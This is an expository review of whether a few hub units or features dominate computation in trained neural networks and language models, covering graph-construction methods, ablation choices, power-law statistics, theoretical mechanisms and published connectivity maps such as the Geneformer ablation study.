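# Do a few hub features dominate internal computation in trained networks?

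## What counts as a hub, and how dominance is measured

A neural network is a program made of a very large number of simple arithmetic units, and training sets the strengths of the connections between them. After training, a few units have far more connections than the rest, or far stronger ones. Researchers call these units hubs, a term from the study of other kinds of networks, such as airline routes and social networks.

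Hubs may do most of a network's computation, or they may only stand out while thousands of ordinary units do it together. The difference matters to anyone who wants to understand or supervise a model. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) studied five language models of two to four billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Even these have between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons of the kind described below, too many for anyone to inspect one at a time. If one per cent of those neurons did most of the computation, an auditor could learn a great deal about the model by studying a few thousand of them. If the computation were spread across all the neurons, the same few thousand would explain very little, however conspicuous they were.

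### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. This vector is the beginning of the residual stream. Every layer takes the stream as its input and adds its own output to it. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the stream after layer i is

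r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

where a(i) is the output of the layer's attention block and m(i) the output of its MLP block. A single coordinate of the stream is a residual dimension. Some papers call it a neuron or a channel, which invites confusion with the MLP neurons below.

An attention block contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes how much weight to give to each of the tokens so far and passes on a weighted mixture of information from them. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block treats each token separately. It expands the vector into a longer list of hidden values, applies a nonlinear function to them, and compresses the result back to the original length. Each hidden value is an MLP neuron. Before each block the model also normalises the stream, usually by dividing the vector by the root mean square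 of its entries, so a single very large coordinate raises the divisor and shrinks all the others. After the last layer the model converts the stream into logits, one score for each possible next token.

Many individual neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them awkward to analyze, so researchers often work with features, which are directions in the space of activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds features by learning to approximate each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. A transcoder replaces the MLP block, using a few active features to predict the block's output from its input, so that researchers can follow influence from feature to feature across layers. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a transcoder with 30 million features on the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. An average of 235 features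 were active per token, and the reconstruction error was 21.7%. Whether a feature is a hub therefore depends on the learned dictionary as well as on the model.

Arora and colleagues doubt that the extra step is always necessary. On a test of subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 MLP neurons reproduced the model's behaviour almost perfectly. A circuit is a small subset of units that accounts for a given behaviour, together with the connections between them. Its units can change from one input to the next.

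### Four kinds of connection

Because every block adds its output to the same stream, almost any unit can influence any unit in a later layer. A map of connections is therefore informative only once researchers decide which connections to count. They commonly do this in one of four ways, which produce different graphs of the same model.

The most direct method is to read connections off the weights. Each feature adds a particular vector to the residual stream when it is active, and each later feature responds to a particular vector in the stream. The inner product of these two vectors is the strength of the connection, which Ameisen and colleagues call a virtual weight. This method requires no input text, but interference can make it misleading. Because millions of features share one stream, two features that are never active together can still have a large virtual weight between them, even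 though that connection never affects what the model does. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the largest virtual weights of a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the connected features had no clear relation to games.

Another option is to connect units whose activity rises and falls together over a large body of text. This removes pairs that are never active together, but it does not show that one unit influences the other, since both may respond to the same word. Ameisen and colleagues combine the two approaches by multiplying each virtual weight by a measure of how often and how strongly its two features are active together. This made the game feature's connections much easier to interpret. It also moved some connections with extremely small virtual weights to the top of the list, so the corrected graph may have different hubs from the original.

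The rule for drawing edges can determine whether a network appears to have hubs. In an example from outside neural networks, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025, *Scale-Free Graph-Language Models*) linked each document in several citation databases to the five documents most similar to it. A few documents collected a great many links when similarity was measured by the angle between word vectors, but this pattern disappeared when it was measured by straight-line distance. Maps of co-activation depend on a similar choice of measure.

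Attribution graphs describe a single input. In the method of Ameisen and colleagues, the edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the strength

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of the source on this prompt and w(s→t) is the combined weight of the direct paths between them, with the attention patterns held fixed. An inactive feature has no outgoing edges at all. Even so, a short prompt can produce millions of edges, and researchers prune the graph before they look at it, typically cutting the number of nodes tenfold at the cost of a fifth of the behaviour explained. Since pruning keeps the nodes with the most influence on the output, some concentration in the final picture comes from the pruning.

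Attributions are also estimates, and their quality varies. Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence of one feature on another in their graphs with the effect of suppressing the first, and found a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 would mean identical ordering. Li and Subramani applied two established attribution methods to the same models and examples. Both methods multiply the change in a unit's activation by a signal passed backwards through the network, and they differ only in how they compute that signal. The rank correlation between their scores was 0.36, and the two circuits they produced for the same task shared 23% of their combined attention heads and MLP blocks. Researchers should check whether a hub found with one attribution method also appears with another before drawing conclusions from it.

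The last method is to intervene by removing one unit, running the model, and recording which other units change. Of the four methods, this comes closest to supporting a causal claim, but it takes the most computation because every unit needs a separate experiment. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, used it on Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. He set each of 4,065 features in one layer to zero in turn and measured the change in every feature of three later layers, over 20 cells. He drew an edge where the change exceeded half a standard deviation and was consistent enough across cells. This produced a graph with 1,393,850 edges, an average of 343 per feature. An earlier study of his, which traced 30 well-understood features over 200 cells and twelve later layers, found an average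 of 1,737 edges per feature. Raw counts like these depend on the procedure used to obtain them, so they cannot be compared across studies.

### Degree, heavy tails and power laws

A unit's degree is the number of connections it has, and its weighted degree is the sum of their strengths. If connections have a direction, a unit has both an in-degree and an out-degree, and it can be a hub by one measure but not the other.

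Most claims about hubs begin with the distribution of degrees. Values far from the average hardly occur in a bell curve but are much more common in a heavy-tailed distribution. A stricter definition requires the tail to fall more slowly than an exponential curve. The best-known heavy-tailed distribution is the power law, in which the probability of a value x is proportional to x^(−α) for all x above some minimum. With α = 2.5, a degree ten times as large is about 316 times as rare, anywhere above that minimum. The log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of x follows a bell curve, can also have a long tail and looks very similar to a power law over a limited range.

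A power law forms a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, but a straight line doesn't prove a power law, even though researchers long treated it as proof. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) drew 100 values each from a power law, a log-normal and an exponential distribution, and all three samples looked roughly straight. Fitting a line can also give the wrong exponent. They generated 10,000 whole numbers from a power law with α = 2.5, and the usual line fit to the histogram gave an exponent of 1.5, with an error estimate too small to reveal the mistake.

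The test they propose begins by estimating the exponent with the formula

α = 1 + n / Σ ln(x / x_min)

where the sum runs over the n values above the minimum x_min. They choose x_min so that the fitted curve lies as close as possible to the data. They then ask whether the fit is believable. A computer generates many artificial data sets from the fitted power law, fits each one afresh, and counts how often the artificial data lie further from their own fit than the real data do from theirs. If this happens in a tenth of cases or fewer, they reject the power law. Passing is weak evidence in a small sample: with 100 values, the log-normal and exponential data passed too. The last step is therefore a direct comparison, which computes how probable the data are under the power law and under a rival such as the log-normal, and whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

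The comparison needs a null model, a description of what one would see if there were no effect. Here the null model is that the two distributions fit equally well. Experiments on networks also need a null model, because removing any units would lower accuracy somewhat. When Li and Subramani remove a set of units, they also test removing a random set of the same size, with the same mixture of attention heads and MLP blocks, and count only the damage beyond what the random removal causes.

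Genuine power laws are uncommon. Broido and Clauset (2019), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, applied the test to 928 biological, social, technological and other networks, and only 4% met their strictest criteria. The log-normal fit better in 48% of cases and the power law in 12%, with the rest undecided. The finding is contested. *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) argues that standard tests can wrongly reject a power law. Using a method from statistical physics, it finds that many networks are consistent with a power law once their limited size is taken into account. Holme (2019), in *Rare and everywhere*, attributes much of the controversy to terminology.

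### The share held by the top 1%

Dominance depends on how much of the total the largest units hold. The shape of the curve does not determine that share, so the dispute over the shape can stay open.

Two networks might each have 1,000 units and a total connection strength of 100,000, an average of 100 per unit. In the first, the ten strongest units have 500 each, which is 5% of the total together, and the other 990 average 96. In the second, the ten strongest have 6,000 each, or 60% of the total together, and the others average about 40. A histogram of connection strength would look skewed for either network, and a researcher could truthfully report hubs in both, but the hubs dominate only the second.

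From here on, dominance is measured by the share of the total held by the top 1% of units, which would be 1% if all units were equal. For an ideal power law with an exponent α above 2, the top fraction P of units holds a share of P^((α−2)/(α−1)). The top 1% therefore hold 66% of the total when α = 2.1, 22% when α = 2.5, and only 6% when α = 3.5. The share also varies widely among log-normal distributions. If the standard deviation of the natural logarithm is 1, the top 1% hold 9%, and if it is 2 they hold 37%, which is more than under many power laws. Knowing whether degrees follow a power law is therefore not enough to determine whether a few units dominate.

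How dominant the hubs in the Geneformer map appear depends on the measure. Kendiukhov describes the map's degree distribution as heavy-tailed and suggests that a small number of hubs act as bottlenecks that information must pass through. The best-connected feature has 2,138 edges, against a median of 284. The twenty best-connected features together have 32,044 edges, or 2.3% of the total, and the next 21 have between 1,001 and 1,327 each. These 41 features are the top 1%, and they have about 4% of the edges, which is four times an equal share but far from a majority. Counting edges gives barely detectable effects the same weight as very strong ones, and effect strength may be more concentrated than the number of edges. On the published counts, though, Geneformer resembles the first of the two imaginary networks.

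Measured dominance depends on the choice of unit. Gemma 2 2B has 234 attention heads and MLP blocks, so one per cent of them is about two, and either could be an MLP block with thousands of neurons. Those two components could have a high share even if the neurons inside them contributed equally.

### What removal measures

A unit's share of connections doesn't measure how much the model's computation depends on it. To measure that, researchers usually remove the unit and see how much worse the model performs. This is called ablation. Later layers still need some number in the unit's place, and *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) observes that a transformer has no natural value that stands for "nothing". Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the unit's average over many inputs, and resample ablation uses the unit's value on some other input.

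*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains the difference by splitting a unit's output into a constant average and a part that varies with the input. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the variation. Suppose a unit's value averages 1,000 and always stays between 999 and 1,001. Zero ablation changes it by about 1,000, giving later layers a value they never encountered in training, while mean ablation changes it by at most 1. A researcher could conclude from zero ablation that the unit is indispensable, or from mean ablation that it does almost nothing. Language models do contain a few activations that are hundreds or thousands of times larger than typical ones.

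Zero ablation and mean ablation have nearly the same effect when the average activation is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the damage the two methods do across a range of grammatical tests. The correlation was between 0.988 and 0.999 in five models whose units had averages very near zero, but 0.541 in GPT-2, where averages often differ from zero. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) also found little difference between the methods for the five attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B that matter most to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Scores fell by 40.6% under zero ablation and by 36.3% under mean ablation.

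Even when the two methods agree, both may overstate a unit's importance. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, point out that replacing a component's output deletes information the model needed, but can also insert misleading information, so that later layers treat the input as a different one or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training. To reduce the second effect, they search for the constant that does the least damage on average. In GPT-2 small, on sentences where the model must work out which of two people receives an object, the damage from this optimal constant for the median component was 11.1% of the damage from zero ablation and 33.0% of the damage from mean ablation. For a typical component on that task, most of the damage from zero ablation therefore comes from using zero as the replacement.

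The choice of replacement matters even more when researchers do the reverse, keeping a small set of parts and replacing everything else. *Through the Looking Glass* reports that removing the important parts gave results within seven percentage points of each other with all three replacements. Keeping only those parts preserved the model's prediction in 33% of cases with zeros elsewhere and in 3% with resampled values. The 33% figure overstates how well those parts work on their own, because the zeros also remove components that were pushing the model away from the prediction. A claim that a few parts are sufficient for some behaviour therefore depends on the replacement used to test it.

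### Three separate questions

A unit may be large, be widely connected, or carry information that varies with the input. Studies of hubs often test for one of these properties and draw conclusions about another.

Size is the easiest to establish, from the magnitude of a unit's activations or weights. Establishing connectedness requires a degree or weighted degree and a statement of which of the four kinds of connection it counts. Neither shows how much information a unit carries. The unit with values between 999 and 1,001 is very large, and every later layer may depend on it, but it works more like a fixed setting and carries almost no information about which sentence the model is reading.

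To test for information one can swap a unit's activation for its activation on a different input. Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, pair this swap with zero ablation of the same component. They take the model's preference for the correct answer over a wrong one, Y, and compute for each intervention

ST = E[(Y − Y_changed)²] / (2 Var(Y))

which expresses the disturbance relative to the normal variation in Y. If the swap disturbs the model more than the zero does, wrong content is worse than no content, and the component evidently transmits something specific to the input. If the zero does more harm, the model needs the component to be present but is less particular about what it contains.

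On questions of fact, the two tests rank components differently. Among the 24 attention and MLP blocks in GPT-2 small, the first MLP block ranked ninth under zero ablation but first under the swap test, and swapping its output caused 2.31 times as much disturbance as zeroing it. In one example, the model correctly completed "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" with "Yahoo". Guo and colleagues then replaced that one block's output at the final token with its output on a sentence about the location of the Cologne Carnival, and the correct answer dropped from first place to 95th. For the late MLP blocks, swapping caused about as much disturbance as zeroing, or less. The labels apply to a task and a set of inputs, so a block that transmits content when the model recalls facts may do something else when the model completes a repeated pattern.

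## Theoretical reasons to expect hubs

Before training, a network's weights are small random numbers, so the units in a layer differ only by chance. Arguments that some units should become hubs during training draw on the study of growing networks, the statistics of language and the mathematics of weight matrices. These arguments differ on which units would become hubs and how much those units would dominate. An opposing argument is that training should spread computation out, because models pack many features into few dimensions.

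### Preferential attachment

The best-known explanation of hubs is preferential attachment, in which new members of a network tend to connect to members that already have many connections. Barabási and Albert (1999), in *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks*, turned this idea into a simple growth rule. A network starts with a few nodes. At each step a new node arrives and makes m connections, choosing an existing node i with probability

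Π(i) = k(i) / Σ k(j)

where k(i) is the degree of node i and the sum runs over all the nodes. A node with twenty connections is therefore ten times as likely to gain the next one as a node with two. Early differences grow, and by step t a node that joined at step t(i) has about m√(t/t(i)) connections. After 10,000 steps, a node that joined at step 100 has ten times as many as a newcomer. The degrees settle into a power law with an exponent of 3.

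In a network that followed the rule exactly with that exponent, the top 1% of nodes would hold 10% of all connections. This is ten times an equal share, but the other nodes would still hold 90%.

Hubs can matter more than their share of connections suggests. Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000), in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, deleted nodes from a simulated network of this kind with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 connections, then measured the average shortest path between the remaining nodes. Deleting a random 5% of nodes did not change the average, while deleting the best-connected 5% doubled it. On a map of the internet, deleting the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled it. If trained neural networks had the same structure, ablating a few hubs would do a lot of damage, while ablating random units would do little.

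However, path length means little in a transformer. Units in different layers connect directly through the residual stream, so removing one unit doesn't lengthen the path between two others. Albert and colleagues also modelled only the paths, not the information that passes along them. Their result suggests an experiment on neural networks but doesn't settle how it would turn out.

The growth rule is also hard to transfer, because engineers fix the number of units before training starts and all the connections exist from the beginning. When Barabási and Albert kept the preference but added connections among a fixed set of nodes, a power law appeared at first but disappeared as all the nodes became connected to one another. When they kept the growth but dropped the preference, highly connected nodes became exponentially rare. Growth is not strictly necessary, since *Evolving Networks and the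 Development of Neural Systems* (2009) describes fixed-size networks in which nonlinear rewiring can produce power-law degrees. The question is whether gradient descent, the training procedure that repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly to reduce error, has a similar effect.

De Jong, Meigel and Rulands (2025), in *Emergent weight morphologies in deep neural networks*, argue that it does. A weight leading into a neuron affects the output only through the weights leading out of it, so a neuron with strong outgoing weights also learns its incoming weights faster. They define a neuron's connectivity, r, as its share of the weight entering the layer multiplied by its share of the weight leaving it. Early in training, their equation for neuron j can be rearranged as

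dr(j)/dt ≈ r(j) × [c(j) − Σ c(i)√r(i)]

where c(j) is a growth rate that depends on the neighbouring layers, and the sum runs over all the neurons in the layer. As in preferential attachment, the change is proportional to the connectivity a neuron already has. But the bracket is positive only for neurons whose growth rate is above a weighted average for the layer, so some neurons gain while others shrink. The layer splits into a strongly connected group and a weakly connected group, which is not a power law.

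De Jong and colleagues observed the predicted structure in small networks with ten hidden layers of about ten neurons each. The structure broke down when the initial weights varied more widely, though some of those networks were still accurate. Their derivation assumes a squared-error loss, but language models are normally trained with a different loss. Layers of ten neurons are also too small to test whether 1% of a much larger layer would dominate.

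Self-reinforcing advantage is clearer in mixture-of-experts models, where a small gating network chooses which of several parallel blocks, or experts, will process each input. *Learning Factored Representations in a Deep Mixture of Experts* (2013) describes how the experts that perform best on the first few examples receive larger gating weights, so they train more and their gating weights rise again. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017) reports the same imbalance and corrects it with an extra loss term that encourages equal use. The cycle depends on the gate, which concentrates training on the experts that already have larger weights, and an ordinary MLP block has no such gate.

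Gradient descent may also have a counterpart to growth. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin et al., 2025) analyses two-layer networks whose initial weights are almost zero. At first every neuron has a negligible effect on the output, and then neurons become active one at a time. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) explains that the next neuron to activate is the one best aligned with what the active neurons have not yet learned. This doesn't depend on how well connected the existing neurons are, so it is growth without preferential attachment, which produced no hubs in Barabási and Albert's simulations.

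Hou and Kwok (2018), in *Power Law in Sparsified Deep Neural Networks*, tested for preferential attachment directly. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, deleted the weakest 90% of its connections in each layer, and retrained and froze the rest. They then let the network form new connections while it learned a second task, and found that more of these formed between units that already had many connections. In their equations, when the number of units is fixed, each unit's degree grows in proportion to its starting degree, so the distribution keeps the shape it had after the first task. This kind of preferential attachment therefore preserves hubs but doesn't create them. A simpler explanation for the result is that a unit carrying a useful signal would attract connections in both tasks.

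A heavy-tailed distribution would not identify the mechanism that produced it either. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) notes that researchers often treat power-law degrees as evidence of preferential attachment, even though the networks it generates differ in other ways from random networks with the same degrees. For example, in *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, Hu (2026) studied six open language models, linking two tokens whenever their input vectors pointed in sufficiently similar directions. The degrees had a heavy tail with a fitted exponent of 2.19, but random vectors with the same mean and covariance produced a comparable tail without any growth. In every model, at least 99 of the 100 best-connected tokens contained no letters or digits and were mostly punctuation joined to line breaks.

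Geometry alone can produce such hubs. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025) explain in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* that distances between random points become nearly equal in high dimensions. A point slightly closer to the centre than the rest then becomes the nearest neighbour of many others, without being meaningfully close to them.

### Word frequencies

In a large body of text, the second most common word appears about half as often as the most common, the third about a third as often, and so on. This pattern, in which frequency is roughly proportional to 1/rank, is called Zipf's law. If the features inside a model also follow it, features for common concepts will be active more often and have more opportunities to interact with other features.

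There is some evidence that feature firing frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law. Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries of about 16,000 to 65,000 features on Gemma 2 2B. Through the middle of the frequency ranking, firing frequency fell roughly as 1/rank, with exponents between 1.00 and 1.20, but the rarest features fired less often than this pattern predicts. The exponents are approximate because they come from straight lines fitted on logarithmic scales. Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Terms*, found approximately Zipfian frequencies among 32,768 features from text-search models. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) suggests that features follow Zipf's law for much the same reason as words, but leaves the mechanism to future work.

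A small calculation shows how much skew this could produce. Suppose a dictionary has 10,000 features, and the feature of rank r fires on a fraction 1/(2r) of tokens, independently of all the others. The most common feature fires on half of all tokens, and about five features are active at a time. Features r and s fire together on a fraction

1/(2r) × 1/(2s) = 1/(4rs)

of tokens. In a million tokens, features 1 and 2 fire together 125,000 times, and features 10 and 20 do so 1,250 times. Features 1,000 and 2,000 fire together about once in eight million tokens. If co-firings count as connections, the top 1% of features have 52% of the total weighted degree.

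These imaginary features have no influence on one another, so their hubs come entirely from the data. Dividing each pair's co-firing rate by the rate expected from chance gives 1 for every pair, and the hubs disappear. Researchers should therefore correct a map of real features for frequency before interpreting its hubs as part of the model's computation. The same problem affects attribution graphs averaged over many prompts, where a feature active on half the prompts will accumulate more edges than a rare one even if the two are equally influential when active.

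The argument is weak where it infers that features that fire often are important to the network's computation. Clavié and colleagues ranked documents by applying BM25, a standard search formula, to the features. BM25 gives less weight to terms that occur in many documents, because they do little to distinguish documents. The features that fire alongside the most other features therefore counted least in the ranking, yet the method matched or outperformed the usual scoring of the single-vector models they tested.

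Token frequency does shape what models predict. Nielsen and colleagues gave five language models 50,000 short passages from each of three collections of text and recorded the ten most likely next tokens for each passage. Every model had at least one token that made the top ten for more than 10,000 passages. These prediction hubs were mostly common tokens such as "the", "and" and commas. For Pythia, the rank correlation between how often a hub made the top ten and its frequency in the collection the passages came from was 0.71, but it fell to 0.25 when they used frequencies from a collection of books instead. Pythia's predictions already had hubs at the start of training, when their relation to word frequency was much weaker. Training on language therefore seems to affect which tokens become hubs more than whether hubs exist. However, these hubs are in the model's output, and the units that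 produce that output may be much more evenly connected.

Training a model on data without Zipf's law would be a more direct test. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, built such data from random walks on a network of about 8,000 nodes with no power laws in its structure. The error of transformers trained on these walks still fell as a power law as the models and data sets grew, so a model's performance can follow a power law even when its data doesn't. The study measured prediction error and not connections, so whether hubs would also form without Zipf's law remains open.

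### Weight spectra and rare-token neurons

Another argument starts from the eigenvalues of X = WᵀW, where W is a weight matrix. Each eigenvalue measures how strongly W amplifies inputs along the corresponding eigenvector, and the full set of eigenvalues is called the spectrum. If the weights are independent random numbers of similar size, the eigenvalues stay within a limited range, but after training some can be far larger than the rest.

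Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney's theory of heavy-tailed self-regularisation holds that successful training produces heavy-tailed spectra in certain weight matrices, as the network organises itself towards a critical state between order and chaos. Researchers commonly measure the tail with the Hill estimator,

α = [(1/k) Σ ln(λ(i)/λ(k))]⁻¹

where λ(1) to λ(k) are the k largest eigenvalues. A lower α means a heavier tail, and values below 2 typically count as heavy-tailed.

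A few very large eigenvalues might seem to imply a few very strong units, but an eigenvector can spread over every unit in a layer. Two versions of X for a layer with two input units illustrate the difference:

| Version of X | Eigenvalues | Sum of squared weights, unit 1 | Sum of squared weights, unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| rows (9, 0) and (0, 1) | 9 and 1 | 9 | 1 |
| rows (5, 4) and (4, 5) | 9 and 1 | 5 | 5 |

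The two layers have identical spectra, but only one has a dominant unit. The spectrum still sets an upper limit on dominance, because the ten largest sums of squared weights can never add up to more than the ten largest eigenvalues do. A heavy-tailed spectrum therefore allows hubs but doesn't show that any exist. To find them, researchers would have to examine the eigenvectors or the units themselves.

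In *Distributed Specialization*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) examined both spectra and individual neurons. They mean-ablated each neuron in the last MLP block of several GPT-2 and Pythia models and measured the change in prediction error on rare tokens. Most neurons had almost no influence, but about 1%, which they call rare-token neurons, had more than a power law fitted to the next group would predict. No such group appeared for common tokens, although the Zipf argument gives reason to look for hubs there. In an earlier paper, *Emergent Specialization* (2025), they found that the group forms gradually during training, while its weight spectrum becomes heavier-tailed than that of randomly chosen neurons.

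A conference abstract of *Distributed Specialization* gives Hill exponents of 1.57 to 4.30 for rare-token neurons and 6.37 to 9.33 for the random groups. The difference is large, though some rare-token values are above the usual threshold of 2.

Despite the heavier tails, the rare-token neurons did not form a clearly separate module. Liu, Wang and Li linked neurons by how much information their activations shared, then calculated modularity, which compares the strength of connections within groups with the strength expected by chance. The conference abstract reports scores of 0.05 to 0.11, against 0.04 to 0.09 for random neurons. The full paper reports 0.27 to 0.39, against 0.15 to 0.19, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of five models. The rare-token neurons may therefore cluster more than the abstract suggests.

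The ablations show that a small group of neurons has an unusually large effect on one kind of prediction. Modularity doesn't determine whether these neurons are hubs, because a network can have either hubs or separate modules without the other. Their input, at least, appears to come from many places. In the full paper, removing a single influential attention head changed these neurons' activations about as much as removing a random one, while removing all the heads in a layer reduced the activations by 45% to 50%.

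### Superposition and redundancy

A language model has to represent far more concepts than its residual stream has dimensions. It can do so by giving them directions that overlap slightly, which is called superposition. When concepts greatly outnumber dimensions, the largest overlap between any two directions must be at least about 1/√m, where m is the number of dimensions and an overlap of 1 means the directions are identical. With 4,096 dimensions, this minimum is 1/64.

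In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) varied the amount of superposition in a small model trained to compress a long list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. With weak superposition, the model represented the most common features almost without interference and did not represent the rest, while with strong superposition it represented all of them with some overlap. They also analysed four families of open language models and found strong superposition in all of them.

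Under weak superposition, a dimension devoted to a very common feature would be active far more often than one devoted to a rare feature, so Zipf's law in the data would produce hub dimensions. Under strong superposition, each dimension carries a little of many features, so these differences should largely average out, and no small set of residual dimensions or neurons should dominate.

This argument applies to dimensions and neurons more than to features. Even under strong superposition, common features in the small model tended to have longer vectors, so they could still be hubs. The averaging also assumes that no coordinate has a special role. The small model has no transformer layers, whereas real MLP blocks apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which makes individual neurons significant in a way that arbitrary directions are not. The averaging must fail at least for the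 few residual dimensions that hold extremely large activations.

Redundancy does not rule out hubs. Hou and Kwok deleted 90% of the connections in each layer of their digit classifier except the last and retrained the rest, and its accuracy went from 98.09% to 98.21%. The network may have stayed accurate because it doesn't depend on any small part, but a network dominated by hubs could also lose its weakest connections, which were the ones deleted. Retraining also gave the remaining connections a chance to compensate. To distinguish the two explanations, one would have to remove the strongest units without retraining and compare the damage with that from removing random units. The difference should be very large if hubs dominate and modest if the computation is spread out.

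## Maps of connections among features and neurons

Theory gives reasons to expect hubs in a trained network, but it does not predict what share of the connections they will have. Researchers can measure that share by graphing a whole layer or model and counting every connection. The result depends heavily on how they construct the graph, and some methods create hubs that play no part in the computation.

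### The Geneformer map

The Geneformer map, whose edges come from ablations, has the firmest causal basis. Geneformer processes a cell's active genes as a language model processes words, with one token per gene. Kendiukhov studied layer 5 of this 18-layer model with a sparse autoencoder of 4,608 features, of which 4,065 were active on at least one token in a thousand. He measured the effects of each ablation in layers 6, 11 and 17.

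An edge counted only if the effect was larger than half a standard deviation in either direction (measured by Cohen's d) and had a consistency score above 0.7. The three later layers contain 13,824 features in total, and the average source feature has edges to 2.5% of them. Even the best-connected feature has no detectable effect on about 85% of them.

The published counts also limit the share of edges that larger groups of hubs can have. The 72 features with more than 1,000 edges have between 84,096 and 101,048 edges in total. These limits come from adding the known total for the top 20 to the smallest and largest possible totals for the other 52. The same method gives wider limits for the 759 features with more than 500 edges.

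| Best-connected features | Share of all features | Share of all edges |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5% | 2.3% |
| 41 | 1.0% | about 4% |
| 72 | 1.8% | 6.0% to 7.3% |
| 759 | 18.7% | 31% to 57% |

Even the 72 features have only three or four times an equal share of the edges, and the other 98% of features have at least 92% of them.

Kendiukhov compares the distribution to those of scale-free networks, whose degrees follow a power law, but does not fit a power law to it. The tail appears too short for one. Under a power law, doubling the threshold always divides the number of features above it by the same factor. In his counts, 759 features have more than 500 edges, 72 have more than 1,000 and 2 have more than 2,000, so the first doubling divides the number by about 10 and the second by 36. The tail still falls somewhat more slowly than an exponential curve, which would make it heavy-tailed in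 the stricter sense. This is only a rough check, because just two features have more than 2,000 edges.

Several choices in the method affect which features count as hubs. Cohen's d divides each change by the normal variation of the later feature, so a tiny change in a steady feature can count as much as a large change in a variable one. The map includes only outgoing edges, half of which lead to layer 6, the next layer. Kendiukhov reports no correction for how often each feature is active, so some of the skew could come from frequency alone, as with the imaginary Zipfian features.

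These limits matter for his suggestion that the hubs are bottlenecks. A feature with many outgoing edges influences many others, but a bottleneck must also be hard to bypass. To test that, he would have had to remove the hubs together and see whether information still reached the later layers.

Kendiukhov did remove features in groups of three, though he chose them by biological function and not by degree. He compared the joint effect with the sum of the separate effects:

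R = |d(ABC)| / (|d(A)| + |d(B)| + |d(C)|)

An R of 1 would mean that the effects add up. The average was 0.59 for features with related functions, and only 7 of 5,000 measured effects were larger than the sum. He interprets this as redundancy, with several features carrying copies of the same information. However, each group contained one feature from layer 0, one from layer 5 and one from layer 11. If the first feature drives the second, removing the first also removes some of the second's effect, so the sum counts that part twice. A low R can therefore also come from features that work in sequence.

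The two best-connected features match known biological functions, the suppression of gene expression and a step in cell division. Eight of the top 20 match nothing in the standard databases, including the third best-connected, which has 1,951 edges. A researcher who examined only labelled features would miss all eight. But 12 of the top 20 (60%) have a label, compared with 54% of all features, so hubs are not less likely than other features to be labelled. Kendiukhov's conclusion that unlabelled hubs dominate the graph therefore does not fit his own table.

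### Correlations within a layer

Correlation graphs need no interventions, which makes them practical for larger models and many inputs. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, built a separate graph for each text they gave to a model. They recorded the value of every unit in a layer at each of 256 to 1,024 tokens, then computed the Pearson correlation between every pair of units. The correlation is 1 for two units that rise and fall in perfect step and close to 0 for unrelated units. Every pair has some correlation, so a hub is a unit with unusually strong correlations or unusually many strong ones.

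The hubs were very stable from one text to the next. For two small Qwen2.5 models, Zheng and colleagues averaged the graphs over many texts and listed the 50 units with the highest degree. Nearly 40 of these were also hubs in the graph of every text. The smaller model has 896 units in each layer, so a random unit would reach the top 50 on only about 6% of texts.

Because the hubs stay the same whatever the input, an auditor could use a single list of them. The rest of the graph varied only a little with the subject. When Zheng and colleagues averaged the graphs for exam questions in each of ten subjects, the correlation between any two subjects' graphs was above 0.9. Correlations among mathematics, physics and engineering were above 0.98, while their correlations with law were below 0.95. These differences were still large enough to help a simple classifier identify the subject.

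Zheng and colleagues call their units neurons, but the number they list per layer, such as 768 for Pythia-160M, shows that they are residual dimensions. This matters because a few residual dimensions in language models, called outlier dimensions, have extremely large values, which can produce strong correlations from very little data.

Suppose two dimensions are unrelated over a text of 500 tokens, except that both jump to 50 times their normal spread at the first token. Their correlation over the whole text is 0.83, entirely because of that token. If a group of dimensions jump together like this, each will seem strongly connected to all the others.

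More generally, any signal shared by many units can create hubs in a correlation graph. If b(i) is the correlation of unit i with the shared signal, and the units are otherwise unrelated, then

correlation(i, j) ≈ b(i) × b(j)

If one unit has a weight of b = 0.9 on the shared signal and all the others have b = 0.5, that unit has a correlation of 0.45 with each of the others, while the others have a correlation of only 0.25 with one another. It is the hub of the graph even though it influences none of the other units. The shared signal could be an outlier at the first token, the position in the text, or the overall length of the residual vector.

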